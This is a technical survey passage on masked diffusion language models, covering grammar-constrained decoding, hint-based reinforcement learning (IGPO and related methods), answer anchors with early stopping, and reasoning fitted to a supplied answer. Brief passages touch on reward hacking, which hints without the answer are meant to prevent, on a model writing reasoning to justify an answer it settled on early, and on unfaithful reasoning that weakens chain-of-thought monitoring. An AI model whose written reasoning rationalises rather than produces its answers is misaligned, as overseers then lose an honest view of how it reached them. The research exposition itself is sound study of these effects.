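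DIP starts with one example and can add another before each new block. It ranks the available examples in advance, favouring those that resemble the current problem but differ from one another. It is more likely to add an example if the model's confidence has dropped. If μ is the average confidence in the latest block and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average so far, the basic probability of adding one is

$$\frac{1-\mu}{2(1-\bar{\mu})}$$

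When the average confidence so far is 0.9, a block with confidence 0.9 gives a probability of 0.5, and a block with confidence 0.85 gives 0.75. A second factor lowers the probability early in the response, because each extra example slows the rest of the generation.

Li and colleagues tested DIP on GSM8K with up to five examples:

| Method | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, all examples from the start | 6.94 | 78.2% |
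| Fast-dLLM, all examples from the start | 75.87 | 77.7% |
| DIP, mild delay | 86.54 | 77.8% |
| DIP, strong delay | 89.47 | 76.7% |

Most of the speed-up comes from Fast-dLLM, an existing method that stores and reuses earlier computation. DIP makes it 14% to 18% faster. Fast-dLLM already recomputes its stored values at the start of each block, so changing the prompt then adds little computation. An autoregressive model could also continue from a changed prompt, but it would have to recompute values that it otherwise keeps.

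DIP shows that most examples can be added later without much loss of accuracy, at least for one model on one benchmark. It doesn't show that adding text at the right moment improves the answer. A program could use the same confidence signal to detect when a model is doing badly and insert a hint, but Li and colleagues didn't try that.

### Valid syntax between fixed tokens

Supplied tokens are certain to appear in the output as long as the sampler protects them, but the text between them can still be invalid. Suppose a program needs a child's age in JSON, a common data format, and supplies the template {"age": □ □}. If the child is 7, the model has one position too many. It might fill the extra position with a comma, which JSON doesn't allow before a closing brace, and another program then couldn't read the result.

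Han and colleagues' results show how often this happens. Dynamic Infilling Anchors kept nearly all of its tags on GSM8K, but more than a quarter of the responses in the main comparison still broke the format. The researchers also built 10,000 tasks that required the model to extract facts from Wikipedia biographies as JSON. Fixed anchors produced valid JSON in 0.01% of cases and dynamic anchors in 79.84%. With instructions alone, Dream's fine-tuned version managed 66.74% if a program searched the response for the JSON and 52.80% if it accepted only bare JSON after the word "Answer:". Made-up content appeared in 0.15% of the valid outputs with dynamic anchors, compared with about 5% with instructions alone.

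Grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a format's rules, can catch these errors. For an autoregressive model, a program only has to check whether the text so far can be continued within those rules. A masked diffusion model's partial text can have gaps between tokens, so the check must account for those too.

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) presents the first such method for grammars that allow nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. Whenever the model proposes a token, a program checks whether the remaining holes can still be filled to give a valid text. It would accept "int □ { □ 2; }", for example, because this can become "int main() { return 2; }". If no valid filling exists, the program rejects the token and the model proposes another. After too many rejections, the program fills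 in a valid completion itself.

With this method, the share of LLaDA's C++ programs with valid syntax rose from 13.3% to 99.7%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 3.8% to 5.3%. On JSON extraction, valid outputs rose from 77.6% to 100% and correct ones from 43.1% to 49.3%. Enforcing a grammar can prevent errors such as a missing bracket but doesn't ensure that the program does what the user asked.

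The check also works with autoregressive models that fill gaps, and it helps most when there are several gaps. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B produced valid C++ 93.9% of the time with one gap but only 32.9% of the time with three. Mündler and colleagues used the check to raise the three-gap figure to 94.6%, although only 13.5% of those programs passed their tests, up from 11.9%.

**When a valid filling doesn't fit.** Mündler and colleagues' check assumes that a hole can hold any number of tokens. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem. Suppose a model writing C has produced "for ( □" and proposes a closing bracket right after the masked position. The check accepts the bracket because a valid loop header could go between the two brackets. But a loop header needs at least two semicolons, and there is room for only one token, so the program can no longer be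 completed. The model's own token has made the gap too short, just as a badly placed anchor would.

When the model proposes a token, the LAVE method uses the model's current predictions to draw ten ways of filling the holes before it, each with as many tokens as the holes have room for. LAVE accepts the token if a parser finds that at least one of these fillings could continue into a valid text. Ten draws are usually enough. In a test on C++ fragments that could all be completed, at least one draw was valid for 98.1% of fragments with Dream and 97.3% with LLaDA.

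Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on LLaDA, using four times as many denoising steps as Mündler and colleagues had, which probably explains the higher scores without a grammar (all in percent):

| Method | JSON, valid | JSON, correct | C++, valid | C++, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 85.4 | 46.9 | 74.2 | 16.3 |
| Mündler and colleagues' check | 94.8 | 52.1 | 86.1 | 17.8 |
| LAVE | 99.5 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 19.5 |

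LAVE did less well on Java, where some programs needed more than the 256 positions available. Total length affects the results of any such test. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) gives each JSON response 1.5 times the length of the correct answer, a length that a user wouldn't know in advance. It also scores separately whether the output is valid JSON and whether it matches the schema, which lists the fields and types the task requires.

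**Checking several tokens together.** Two tokens can each be valid alone but invalid together, like "New" and "Angeles" in the earlier example. Methods that check proposals one by one then have to reject and retry many times. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a second family of methods that avoids this. The program moves through the row position by position and records every state the grammar could be in after each possible token. This produces a map of all valid fillings, and the program picks the most probable one or draws one at random. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses this approach to guarantee valid output for formats including JSON, database queries and Sudoku.

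These methods combine easily with supplied text, because a fixed token is a position with only one candidate. The map has one layer for each position, so it includes only fillings of the right length. If a template leaves a gap that nothing valid can fill, the program can detect this before the model generates any text.

However, the map can become very large. JSON fields may come in any order, so the program has to track which fields the model has already written. With ten required fields, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Earlier methods avoided this by forcing the fields into one order. Cao and colleagues instead keep the list of written fields separately and update it during generation.

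BFCL is a benchmark in which models call software functions by writing JSON. DiffusionGemma chose and filled in its calls correctly 37.27% of the time when the grammar forced the fields into one order and 81.56% of the time when it allowed any order. A template that fixes every field name in place also forces an order. Cao and colleagues did not test templates, but their result suggests that a developer should put the fields in the order that the model would normally write them.

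Rigid formats are faster to generate. In a JSON extraction example from Google DeepMind, DiffusionGemma finished the whole output in two to three steps because the prompt and the format determined most of the tokens.

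## Reasoning hints that help a model learn from problems it fails

Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization (IGPO), developed by Zhao and colleagues at Meta, puts text into responses during training to improve the model permanently, whereas most of the methods so far shape only the response that contains the text. When LLaDA fails a mathematics problem, IGPO places parts of a worked solution in the response as fixed hints, has LLaDA fill in the rest, and trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer. After training, the model works without hints.

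### Comparing the answers in a group

IGPO builds on a common form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of G responses, and a program gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

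The training program changes the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response shares the same advantage. With eight responses, the possible values include these:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
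| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | |

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The loss also includes a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but that penalty doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The chance rises to 66% at a success rate of 5%, and to 92% at 1%. The model therefore gets the least feedback on the hardest problems, which it most needs to practise.

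### How IGPO adds hints

For each problem, the training program does the following:

1. Have the model write eight responses of 256 positions each. If any of them is correct, go straight to step 6.
2. Take a reference solution, leave out the final answer, and cut the rest into chunks of 5 to 10 tokens.
3. For each of eight new responses, pick a share between 20% and 60% at random. Fix that share of the chunks, also chosen at random, at the positions they have in the reference solution.
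4. Let the model fill the gaps and write the final answer.
5. Check the answers, and use the correct responses to replace up to four of the wrong ones from step 1.
6. Calculate the advantages and update the weights.

If two of the hinted attempts are correct, the group changes from eight wrong answers to six wrong and two correct. The correct responses get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The limit is four replacements because replacing all eight responses with correct ones would make the advantages zero again. If none of the hinted attempts succeeds, the group stays the same.

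In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the area of the largest triangle that fits in a circle of radius 6 cm with one side as a diameter. The hints included the calculation of the base, 2 × 6 = 12 cm, and a passage that started mid-sentence: "of the triangle is the distance from the midpoint of the base". The model wrote "The largest possible height" before that passage. Near the end, it completed the fragment "12 ×" to give ½ × 12 × 6 = 36, the right answer.

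The hints must leave out the final answer. If the answer were fixed in the response, the program would mark every attempt as correct, whatever the model wrote before it. Zhao and colleagues left it out to prevent this kind of reward hacking, in which the model ignores the reasoning and its performance collapses. The last line of a worked solution often contains the result too, so a chunk from that line could still reveal the answer.

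### Learning from text the model didn't write

Training a model to make a response more likely requires calculating how likely the response is now. An exact calculation follows the response through all its denoising steps, which takes too much compute to do in training. Zhao and colleagues use a shortcut from an earlier method, DiffuGRPO. They mask the whole response, run the network once, and read off the probability of each token.

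This shortcut hides the hints as well. The model writes its response with the hints visible, but the update makes that response more likely given only the prompt, which is all the model will have after training. However, the estimate is crude because it treats the tokens as independent. In the earlier example of two cities, it would give "New York" a probability of 25% instead of 50%.

The hint tokens need separate treatment because the model didn't choose them. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 0.98 where the reference solution has "hence". Learning from that token would cause a large update against a confident prediction, for no benefit. IGPO therefore measures the entropy of the model's prediction at each hint position and trains on only the 20% of hint tokens where the model is most uncertain. On GSM8K, this setting gave the highest accuracy and the steadiest training. Learning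 from 80% or all of the hint tokens made accuracy fluctuate more.

### How much the hints improve the model

IGPO reduced the number of all-wrong groups by about 60% compared with ordinary GRPO. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA on short worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of each kind of training, in percent, with AMC scores averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

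| Training added to LLaDA-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 39.0 | 14.5 | 45.0 |
| DiffuGRPO (no hints) | 81.9 | 40.2 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| IGPO | 83.6 | 42.8 | 18.1 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on short solutions | 83.6 | 45.2 | 22.3 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on short solutions, then IGPO | 86.4 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 52.7 |

The full recipe raised the average by 7.7 points, but 5.4 of those came from the fine-tuning, which doesn't involve inpainting. The solutions came from a public collection of 94,000 problems. Many were over 10,000 tokens long, while LLaDA can handle only 4,096 tokens and had 256 positions during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues had another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, rewrite them all in under 1,500 tokens, mostly by cutting repeated checks and second thoughts. Models fine-tuned on the short solutions ended up more accurate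 than models fine-tuned on the long ones, with or without IGPO.

IGPO added the other 2.3 points, though some of those would probably have come from reinforcement learning without hints. When training started from the original LLaDA, DiffuGRPO gained 1.5 points and IGPO gained 3.2, so the hints and IGPO's other changes added about 1.7 points. The table has no matching result for ordinary reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The individual differences are also small. On MATH500, the increase from 45.2% to 47.4% is 11 more problems out of 500. The training curves are better evidence, because they average three runs and show IGPO ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning from both starting points.

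IGPO also preserved more variety in the model's solutions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct fell during training, which suggests that the model was settling on fewer ways to solve each problem. With IGPO, that chance stayed about the same.

Zhao and colleagues also tried fixing the entire reasoning and leaving only the answer for the model to write. This worked better than no hints, but consistently worse than fixing 20% to 60% of the chunks. They explain that the model learns more easily from text it writes itself, because that text is closer to what it would normally produce. The entropy filter may also contribute. If it was on in both conditions, the model learned from only about a fifth of the reasoning when all of it was a hint, but from everything it wrote itself when the hints were partial.

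At the time, the full recipe gave the best results of any masked diffusion model with attention across the whole response. Zhao and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, adding a fourth mathematics benchmark, Minerva. iLLaDA, described earlier, has since reached 89.0% on GSM8K without any reinforcement learning. Diffusion models with other kinds of attention have done even better on harder problems. TraDo-8B, from *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2026), scored 4.5% higher on MATH500 than the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

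Better reinforcement learning without hints can also match IGPO alone. Tang et al. (2026), in *Wd1*, trained LLaDA to 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 in only 20 training steps. IGPO without the fine-tuning reached 83.6% and 42.8% in a 1,440-step run. The papers' settings differ, so these gaps of about one point mean little. The two methods might work together, since IGPO changes which responses the model learns from and Tang et al. changed how it learns from them.

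### Giving an autoregressive model the start of a solution

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses prefilling to train autoregressive models. In its method, the Prefix-RFT mentioned earlier, the model writes all but one of the responses in each group as usual. For the remaining response, the program supplies the beginning of a reference solution and the model writes the rest.

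Prefix-RFT does this for every problem, not just those the model fails. It also needs no extra responses, whereas IGPO generates eight more for each group whose responses are all wrong. IGPO therefore uses more computation than ordinary GRPO when the two are compared over the same number of training steps.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems, with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These are the average scores on their mathematics benchmarks:

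| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 |

The scores can't be compared with IGPO's because the models and benchmarks are different. But both methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning by mixing a reference solution with text the model generates.

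Huang and colleagues also tested whether Prefix-RFT lets a model solve problems it previously could not. They gave each model 2,048 attempts at every problem in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the share of problems the model solved at least once, while Prefix-RFT raised it by 6.67 percentage points in both years. Each edition has 30 problems, so this consistent but small gain amounts to two more problems a year.

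Prefix-RFT uses the same entropy filter as IGPO, and Huang and colleagues tested it more thoroughly. Learning from the 20% of prefix tokens the model was most uncertain about worked best. A random 20% did worse, as did the most uncertain 50% or 80%, and the 20% it was most confident about harmed training. Huang and colleagues explain that when the model is confident, it either already predicts the solution's token, which leaves nothing to learn, or gives that token a very low probability, which causes a sudden large change in the weights.

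When the hint is always the start of a solution, the model gets much less guidance on how to finish. If the prefix length is random, a token a tenth of the way through the solution appears in 90% of prefixes, and a token nine-tenths of the way through appears in 10%. Huang and colleagues reduce this bias by starting training with long prefixes and gradually allowing shorter ones. IGPO avoids it because it can choose a chunk from anywhere in the solution, so every part has the same chance of being a hint.

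The model also has to learn from the prefix. When Huang and colleagues used prefixes only as guidance, excluding their tokens from the update, the results fell to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the model has to write the opening on its own after training. IGPO may depend less on learning from the hints, since during training its model sometimes has to write each part of the solution, including the opening.

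Other methods vary when they give a hint and how much it reveals. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an autoregressive model hints only when its group of responses has no successes, as IGPO does. However, its update scores each response with the hint still in the input, so the model must transfer what it learns to problems without hints. *ADHint* (2025) adjusts the share of the solution it reveals to the problem's difficulty, while IGPO picks the share at random. *ADHint* reports that ignoring difficulty makes training unstable and ties the model too closely to the reference solutions.

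### Whole solutions from a stronger model

Another way to handle a group in which every response is wrong is to add complete solutions from a better model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaDA in *Beyond On-Policy Exploration*, using a method called ERILS. Each group has four responses from LLaDA and two from Qwen3-30B, a larger autoregressive model. ERILS doesn't use inpainting, and it requires a program that can check answers but no reference solutions.

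Qwen3's Sudoku solutions averaged 2,416 tokens, while LLaDA had 256 positions. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3 shorten the solutions to an average of 224 tokens, and LLaDA learned much more from the short versions. Solution length also mattered in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning.

Their second finding, which bears directly on IGPO, is that training collapsed when they compared all six responses with a single average. At the start, LLaDA's Sudoku attempts earned an average reward of 0.08 and Qwen3's earned 0.99, so the group average was about 0.38. An attempt by LLaDA with a reward of 0.3 would be far better than its usual work, but its advantage would still be negative, at −0.08. Training therefore made nearly everything LLaDA wrote less likely, and its responses shrank towards nothing. ERILS avoids this by comparing LLaDA's responses only with one another, which would give the same attempt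 an advantage of +0.22. Qwen3's solutions keep their reward as their advantage.

IGPO also uses one average for hinted and unhinted responses, yet its training was stable. This is probably because it adds hinted responses only when every unhinted one has a reward of zero, so it never penalises an attempt that was better than the model's usual ones. It may also help that the hinted responses are partly in the model's own words. Lee and colleagues describe IGPO but didn't include it in their experiments, so these explanations are untested. Only the original team still seems to have reported gains from IGPO.

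The next table compares ERILS with SPG, the reinforcement learning method it builds on, which uses only LLaDA's own responses. Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target from given numbers. Sudoku scores are the percentage of empty cells filled correctly, and the others are the percentage of problems solved, all with 256 positions:

| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
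| None | 6.7 | 16.8 | 32.4 |
| SPG | 26.8 | 70.7 | 40.0 |
| ERILS | 91.2 | 73.4 | 40.2 |

Outside solutions helped LLaDA greatly on Sudoku, which it almost never solved by itself. On MATH500, where it already solved about a third of the problems, they helped it solve one more problem out of 500, and with 512 positions SPG scored higher than ERILS. This suggests that IGPO's benchmarks may understate what hints can do. On GSM8K, for example, LLaDA could already solve over 80% of the problems, which leaves few all-wrong groups for hints to help with. Nobody has yet tested IGPO on a task like Sudoku.

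Lee and colleagues' other tests support mixing outside text with the model's own. On a sample of Sudoku puzzles, training on Qwen3's solutions alone peaked at 81.6%, compared with 92.7% when the groups included LLaDA's responses. Zhao and colleagues' result on partial hints also supports mixing, although they mixed the two kinds of text within a response instead of within a group.

Fixed text can also help a diffusion model learn without any outside solution. In *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026) take a response the model has half filled, fill the remaining masks in two different ways, and compare the rewards. Both versions share the same visible tokens, so any difference in reward must come from the newly filled ones, and only those are used in the update. This improved LLaDA's results in mathematics and planning without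 generating any more full responses. When every response in a group is wrong, the method helps only if one of the new fillings happens to be correct, so it is less useful than a hint for problems far beyond the model's ability.

### Limits of training with hints

**Reference solutions.** IGPO needs a worked solution, not just the answer, for every problem on which it might have to give a hint. Prefix-RFT's results suggest that the solutions don't have to be numerous or excellent. Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% with the full set of about 45,000 solutions and 37.6% with only 450, compared with 30.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With solutions written by another 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 39.8%. If only the answer is available, a program can hold it in place at the end of the output and have the model fill in the reasoning. *LaViDa-R1*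 (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups with no good responses. The next section covers this approach.

Because the hints keep their original positions, each gap is exactly as long as the text it replaces. When IGPO fixes 40% of the chunks, the gaps average about 19 tokens, whether the model would normally use ten or thirty to explain the step. The model also can't easily take a different approach, because the later hints belong to the reference solution's approach. A correct idea can therefore fail because it doesn't fit the gap or the later hints. Methods that adjust the length of a gap, such as those in the previous section, could help, but Zhao and colleagues used fixed positions throughout.

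**Faulty reasoning.** The program checks only the final answer, which can be correct even when the reasoning is wrong. This is true of most reinforcement learning on mathematics, but hints make it worse. In the earlier problem about Mia's pencils, suppose the hint is "36 − 9 =" and the model fills the gap before it with "3 + 12 = 36". The hint supplies the right number for the next step, so the model still answers 27 and gets full reward. The update then makes the whole response more likely, including the false sum. Without the hint, a model that added 3 and 12 would probably have got 15 and then a wrong final answer, and the training would have discouraged the mistake.

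How often this happens in IGPO is unknown. The trained model gives more correct answers without hints, so faulty steps can't have done much damage to its accuracy. But the benchmarks check only final answers too, so they wouldn't show whether its written reasoning had become less sound.

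## Reasoning written around a visible or fixed answer

When an autoregressive model reasons before it answers, the answer has no position in the text until the reasoning is finished. A masked diffusion model can have one from the start. A program supplies an anchor near the end of the response and leaves a gap on each side of it:

$$\underbrace{\square\;\square\;\cdots\;\square}_{\text{reasoning gap}}\;\;\text{The answer is}\;\;\underbrace{\square\;\cdots\;\square}_{\text{answer gap}}$$

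The program can then read the model's current best answer at any step, while most of the reasoning is still masked. It can also write an answer into the answer gap and have the model fill in reasoning that leads up to it. Horvitz and colleagues call this layout reasoning-as-infilling in a later version of their paper, titled *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

The anchor alone can change accuracy and, as with longer templates, it helps most where ordinary generation works badly. It raised LLaDA's base model from 13.9% to 51.2% on GSM8K, and it raised DreamOn, whose extra training used only code, from 1.4% to 60.6%. Fine-tuned LLaDA gained less than three points, and fine-tuned Dream gained nothing.

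### Stopping once the answer looks settled

In *Thinking Inside the Mask*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the layout to save computation. Their method, ICE, divides the reasoning gap into a few labelled steps and keeps the answer gap masked while the model fills them in. After each pass, the program averages the probability of the top prediction across the answer positions. Once this average reaches a threshold, the program stops filling in the reasoning and fills the whole answer gap in one step. On GSM8K and MATH, the average rose quickly and then stayed high while the model was still filling in its reasoning.

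These are the results on GSM8K and on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. LLaDA-1.5 is a version of LLaDA with further training on preference data:

| Model and test | Ordinary generation | ICE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K, set for speed | 46.55% | 46.01% | 4.12× |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K, set for accuracy | 46.55% | 63.84% | 1.67× |
| LLaDA-8B, MMLU | 49.67% | 62.77% | 133× |
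| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K, set for speed | 45.19% | 45.56% | 3.21× |
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K, set for accuracy | 45.19% | 58.22% | 1.52× |
| LLaDA-1.5, MMLU | 60.35% | 61.09% | 277× |

The GSM8K baselines are weak because Jin and colleagues used a single block for the whole response. With blocks of 32 tokens, LLaDA-8B scores about 77%, well above ICE's best result. The accuracy gain came from the template. Separating the reasoning from the answer raised LLaDA-8B's score to 55.95%, and dividing the reasoning into steps raised it to 64.37%. Adding early stopping lowered it by half a point.

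On MMLU, ordinary generation took 256 passes per question, so the 133-fold speed-up means LLaDA answered after about two, with nearly all of its reasoning still masked. Yet it scored 13 points higher than ordinary generation. The two layouts differ, so this doesn't show that reasoning lowered the score, but LLaDA evidently needed very little of it for these questions.

An average can hide doubt about the one token that matters. Suppose the answer gap has ten positions. Nine of them are certain, because they hold closing punctuation and end-of-sequence tokens, and the last is evenly split between "27" and "36". The average confidence is 0.95, although the answer is a coin toss. Horvitz and colleagues add up the entropies instead, and stop when

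$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{answer gap}} H(a_j \mid \text{prompt, visible text}) < \gamma$$

In the example the sum is 0.69, far above the threshold of 0.1 used for LLaDA on GSM8K. If only one position is uncertain, and only between two tokens, the more likely token must have a probability of about 98% to satisfy the rule. The program then fills the answer gap in the usual way rather than in a single step, which avoids mismatched tokens.

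With this rule, LLaDA ran 1.3 times as fast, and its GSM8K score fell from 79.4% to 78.6%. Early stopping also speeds up parallel decoding. One parallel sampler was 3.3 times as fast as one-at-a-time filling without early stopping and 4.0 times as fast with it, with practically the same accuracy. Dream ran 1.1 times as fast with early stopping and lost three points.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, proposed a similar method called Prophet. It measures how far the top prediction at each answer position leads the runner-up, and it accepts a smaller lead later in the process. In their tests, Prophet made LLaDA 1.63 times as fast on GSM8K and 2.34 times as fast on MMLU, and accuracy stayed within a point of full generation. It did less well when Horvitz and colleagues ran it in their own setup. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions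 about everyday knowledge:

| Test | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 78.8% | 256 |
| GSM8K | Prophet | 74.3% | 165 |
| GSM8K | Entropy, γ = 0.1 | 78.0% | 199 |
| GSM8K | Entropy, γ = 0.2 | 74.8% | 165 |
| CommonsenseQA | None | 72.3% | 256 |
| CommonsenseQA | Prophet | 72.2% | 252 |
| CommonsenseQA | Entropy, γ = 1.2 | 76.2% | 138 |
| CommonsenseQA | Entropy, γ = 1.4 | 75.7% | 103 |

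On GSM8K, both rules lose about four points if they stop after 165 passes, so the reasoning written after that point corrects some answers. On CommonsenseQA, the entropy rule gained up to four points by stopping early, so the later reasoning seems to have made more answers wrong than it corrected.

### How early the right answer appears

Li and colleagues report that up to 97% of GSM8K problems have the right answer after half the denoising steps. This figure covers only problems that LLaDA eventually got right, and only a sampler that picks positions at random. The table shows how often the network's top predictions had matched the correct answer by a given point:

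| Sampler | After a quarter of the steps | After half |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with the anchor "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block | 88.5% | 97.2% |

With the usual sampler and no anchor, most right answers appear in the second half. Li and colleagues explain that the anchor marks where the answer goes. This suggests caution about the second row, because without an anchor the network may favour the right number early but spread its probability over several positions, as with the "return" statement in an earlier section. In that case, the anchor would make an existing answer visible without making the model reach it any sooner.

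In one example from Horvitz and colleagues, LLaDA solved a word problem with almost no visible reasoning. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With the reasoning gap completely masked, LLaDA answered 14. With a loose stopping threshold of 0.7, it correctly answered 18 when the only visible reasoning was "To determine". Those two words contain no arithmetic, and LLaDA's standard sampler carries only visible tokens from one step to the next, so the network must have computed 18 from the problem itself.

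Early answers can also be wrong, and the model may then write reasoning to match. In another problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. The right total is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64. When LLaDA could fill positions in any order, the response developed like this:

| Denoising step | Newly visible text |
|---|---|
| 10 | Solution: 48 |
| 20 | $30 + $18 = 48 |
| 40 | = $18 |
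| 127 | The remaining lines of the calculation |

In the finished text, the eight glasses at full price cost 6 × $5 = $30, 60% of $5 is $3.60, and the other eight glasses cost 5 × $3.60 = $18. The total of 48 was in place before the multiplications, which came last and had to produce 30 and 18, although a reader going from top to bottom would see a careless calculation that ends in 48.

### Writing reasoning for a correct answer

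The same process can produce useful training data if someone supplies the right answer. IGPO has to leave the answer out of its hints, but a program that only collects worked solutions can include it. This helps with the many problem datasets that have answers but no solutions.

Horvitz and colleagues tested a fine-tuned LLaDA on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, and it failed 1,419 of them. For each failed problem, they then fixed the correct answer in place and had the model fill in the reasoning, using MED. GPT-4o rated 43% of these solutions correct, and a Qwen model trained to check mathematical steps rated 38% correct. For solutions from LLaDA's base model, the figures were 36% and 31%.

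Fixing the correct answer improved LLaDA's solution to a problem in which Ms. Warren runs at 6 mph for 20 minutes and walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes. LLaDA first calculated the walk as 2 × ½ = 2 miles, for a total of 4 miles. With the answer fixed at 3, it wrote that she walked 1 mile, and every step was right.

Most solutions still had errors, even with the correct answer at the end. In one problem, Tommy needs 48 pounds of flour, which comes in 10-pound bags at $10 or 12-pound bags at $13. The cheapest option is five 10-pound bags, for $50. With 50 fixed as the answer, LLaDA wrote that 48/10 is 4 bags, which cost $40, and that Tommy should therefore choose the 10-pound bags. The fixed answer of 50 came next, with no explanation for the extra $10.

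Horvitz and colleagues also tested 1,000 of the failed problems with the answer given as a hint in LLaDA's prompt, which is the usual method for autoregressive models. GPT-4o rated 37.0% of the fine-tuned model's solutions correct with the hint in the prompt and 44.1% with the answer fixed in the response. For the base model, the figures were 13.5% and 33.9%. Fixing the answer probably helped the base model more because it had little training in following instructions.

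They then had the base model write solutions for all 7,473 problems, with the answers fixed, and fine-tuned it on the results. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the human-written solutions. Speed-ups are in brackets:

| Fine-tuning data | Full reasoning | Stopping at γ = 0.3 | Stopping at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with an answer anchor | 51.2% | | |
| Human-written solutions | 64.6% | 58.9% (1.4×) | 54.1% (1.7×) |
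| The model's own solutions | 66.1% | 66.2% (1.2×) | 64.7% (1.5×) |

The 1.5-point lead amounts to about 20 of the 1,319 test problems, so the two kinds of data did about equally well. The human-written solutions were also at a disadvantage, because about 12% of them were longer than the 144 tokens available and the researchers cut off the beginning. Still, it's striking that the model's own solutions worked at all, given how many must have contained mistakes. They may mainly have taught the model to lay out a calculation and state an answer in the expected form.

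In the two right-hand columns, the model trained on human-written solutions lost 5.7 points at a 1.4× speed-up, while the one trained on its own solutions lost 1.4 points at 1.5×. Learning from reasoning fitted to known answers may make a model depend less on the reasoning it writes. Or the confidence of the model trained on its own solutions might be a better guide to when it can stop. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

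### Scoring unfinished reasoning

A program that has the correct answer a* can also use the answer gap to judge reasoning before it is complete. The score is the log-probability of the correct tokens, given what is visible so far:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{answer gap}} \log p_\theta(a_j = a_j^{*} \mid \text{prompt, visible text})$$

The answer to the pencil problem is the single token "27". If its probability rises from 0.2 at the start to 0.8 after the model writes "3 × 12 = 36", the score rises from −1.61 to −0.22. If the model writes "3 + 12 = 15" instead and the probability falls to 0.05, the score drops to −3.00. A training program could reward the first step and penalise the second without waiting for the final answer.

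Horvitz and colleagues tested how well the score at each stage predicted whether LLaDA would get the problem right. It predicted this better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built to grade reasoning steps, but the comparison favours the score because the grading model doesn't receive the correct answer. The score may also partly measure how easy a problem is. If LLaDA already favours the right answer before any reasoning, the score is high regardless of the quality of the steps.

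Autoregressive models can produce the same kind of score if a program appends "The answer is" to the unfinished reasoning and runs an extra pass. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, this score was a weak predictor of the outcome until late in the solution. However, the comparison included only the roughly half of solutions that ended within 128 tokens.

The score can also filter solutions written for a known answer. Horvitz and colleagues revealed each solution from left to right and averaged the score along the way. When a solution that GPT-4o judged correct is compared with one it judged flawed, the correct one has the higher average 74% of the time. Filtering by this average would remove many flawed solutions from a training set, but far from all.

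### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

People often read a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer, and some use it to monitor the model. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this is justified when the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can influence the answer directly, and the steps may look plausible without having produced it.

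By this definition, reasoning written for a supplied answer is never faithful, even if every step is sound, because it rationalises an answer that did not come from the reasoning. The finished response does not show that the answer was supplied.

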